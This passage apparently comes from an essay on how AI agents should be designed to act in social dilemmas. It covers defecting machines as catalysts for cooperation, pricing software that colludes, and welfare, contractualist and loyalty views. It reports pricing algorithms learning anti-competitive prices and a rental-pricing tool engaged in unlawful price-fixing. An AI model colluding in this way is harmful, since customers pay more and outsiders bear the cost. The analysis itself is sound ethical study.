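The best reply is that this doesn't require deceiving anyone. A city could announce how many machines there are and that they never yield, much as police forces say that they use unmarked cars. In the model, people respond to the overall chance of meeting a cooperator, so the announcement might help them adjust faster. But a general announcement wouldn't satisfy laws that require a machine to identify itself to each person. It could also backfire, because in one experiment people cooperated less when they knew that others might be using AI.

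Adding defecting machines can be harmless when one designer does it but harmful when several do. If one carmaker adds 40 always-defecting machines per 100 people, people earn 0.857. If two carmakers each add that many, people all still cooperate, but their earnings fall to 0.778. With five carmakers, earnings fall to 0.667.

Supporters have a good answer in the snowdrift game, because owners would have a reason to stop making their machines defect. With 80 defecting machines per 100 people, each machine earns 0.667, while one that switched to cooperating would earn 0.778. But a designer who wants to raise human cooperation isn't guided by the machine's earnings and may not switch. A regulator could cap the number of defecting machines, but it would have to know the payoffs well enough to set the right cap and be able to count the machines on the road.

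Finally, people may learn from the machines to defect. Harrell and Traeger found that people became less cooperative with a new partner after playing with one that always defected. But their experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, where the best response to a defector is to defect. In a snowdrift game, where the best response is to yield, people would get practice at yielding and might carry that over to new partners instead.

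People might also blame machines rather than one another for bad results. In the mixed groups that failed to reach the target, 80 per cent of participants thought that humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more. Blaming machines could protect people's trust in each other, but the evidence is weak because it comes from 15 people in five groups. In Harrell and Traeger's experiments, the harm carried over whether or not people thought the defector was a bot.

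Public approval and a cap on the number of agents could in principle answer the objections about consent and competing designers. Experiments can test whether defection spreads as a norm, and the evidence so far is more worrying than reassuring. Even if everything else went well, people would still bear an uneven burden for a scheme that doesn't raise their average earnings.

### When machines cooperate against outsiders

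A designer who objects to machines that defect can't simply make every machine cooperate, because cooperation within a group may harm people outside it. For example, two shops that compete on price are in a social dilemma in which they cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Their customers gain when the shops defect, because they pay less.

Suppose 100 customers each want one item, which costs a shop €4 to supply. All of them buy at €8, but only 80 buy at €10, because the other 20 value the item at €9. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are the same.

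| | The other shop charges €10 | The other shop charges €8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop charges €10** | €240 | €0 |
| **Shop charges €8** | €400 | €200 |

The table shows the first shop's profit in a prisoner's dilemma between two shops. If both shops move from the low price to the high one, they gain €80 between them. The 80 customers who still buy pay €160 more in total, and the 20 who stop buying lose €20 of benefit, so customers lose €180. The shops' cooperation therefore leaves the shops and customers together €100 worse off.

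Pricing software can reach such an outcome without any agreement between the owners. Tsvetkova and colleagues review simulations in which programs learned by trial and error to charge anti-competitive prices without communicating. In experiments with small markets, these programs often colluded more than people did, and people colluded more when such programs were in the market. Studies of petrol stations and online shops support these findings. Software can also stabilize a cartel by predicting demand more accurately.

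Köbis and colleagues cite the example of a rental-pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price-fixing. Its seller had advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

The conditional rules that help people cooperate can also help sellers collude. A pricing program that matches a rival's last price rewards high prices and punishes discounts, just as tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection. In this market, a machine that always undercuts its rivals would be better for buyers. A designer therefore has to count the payoffs of everyone the game affects, including people who don't play it, before building a machine to cooperate.

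### Three ways to choose

After counting everyone's payoffs, a designer still has to decide how to weigh them. A *welfare-maximizer* adds them up and chooses the machine that produces the highest total. In Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the pair's total, so the machine should cooperate unless another rule would get more people to cooperate. In the pricing game, the machine should undercut, because high prices cost customers more than they earn the shops.

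A designer who wants to maximize welfare has little reason to build defecting machines as catalysts for cooperation. The earlier payoff figures show that defecting machines at best match cooperating ones in the snowdrift example, so only a benefit outside the game could justify them.

*Contractualists*, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare individuals' complaints instead of adding up gains and losses. In the snowdrift game of Karpus and colleagues, a person who must always yield to a machine gets 20 points while the machine's owner gets 100. Taking turns would give each 60. The person has a strong complaint against a rule that lets the machine push on every time, and the owner's wish for another 40 points is a weak reply.

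A contractualist need not ask the machine to cooperate with everyone, though. In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner whose machine always cooperates gets nothing from people who always defect, and could reasonably reject a rule that required unconditional cooperation. A rule of cooperating with those who cooperate is easier to justify to both sides. But customers could reject a rule that let shops cooperate to keep prices high, since they would pay more and get nothing in return.

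A *defender of loyalty* holds that a machine should serve the person who relies on it, as a lawyer serves a client. People would hesitate to use an agent that might give up their money to benefit a stranger, who may have an agent too. On this view, the machine should defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as long as it doesn't lie or break the law. It should also keep pushing when the other person is likely to yield. Loyalty therefore gives a designer a more direct reason to build a defecting machine than concern for human cooperation does, and any catalyst effect would be a by-product.

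Loyalty has a weakness in the pricing game, where the agents that collude serve the shops best. The lawyer's role is acceptable partly because courts and professional rules limit what a lawyer may do for a client. Loyal machines would need similar limits, and we can't rely on their owners to set them.

The three views come closest to agreeing in repeated games. Against someone who responds to incentives, a machine that plays tit-for-tat earns its owner 70 points a round, which satisfies the defender of loyalty. The strategy also produces the highest total for the pair and gives neither side a reasonable complaint.

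The three views differ most when a machine meets a stranger once in a prisoner's dilemma and can't tell what the stranger will do. The welfare-maximizer wants it to cooperate, the defender of loyalty wants it to defect, and the contractualist looks for a rule that would bind both sides. But when both sides send machines, even an owner who wants a loyal machine has a reason to support such a rule. If someone could enforce a rule that made every machine cooperate, each owner would get 70 points instead of 30.
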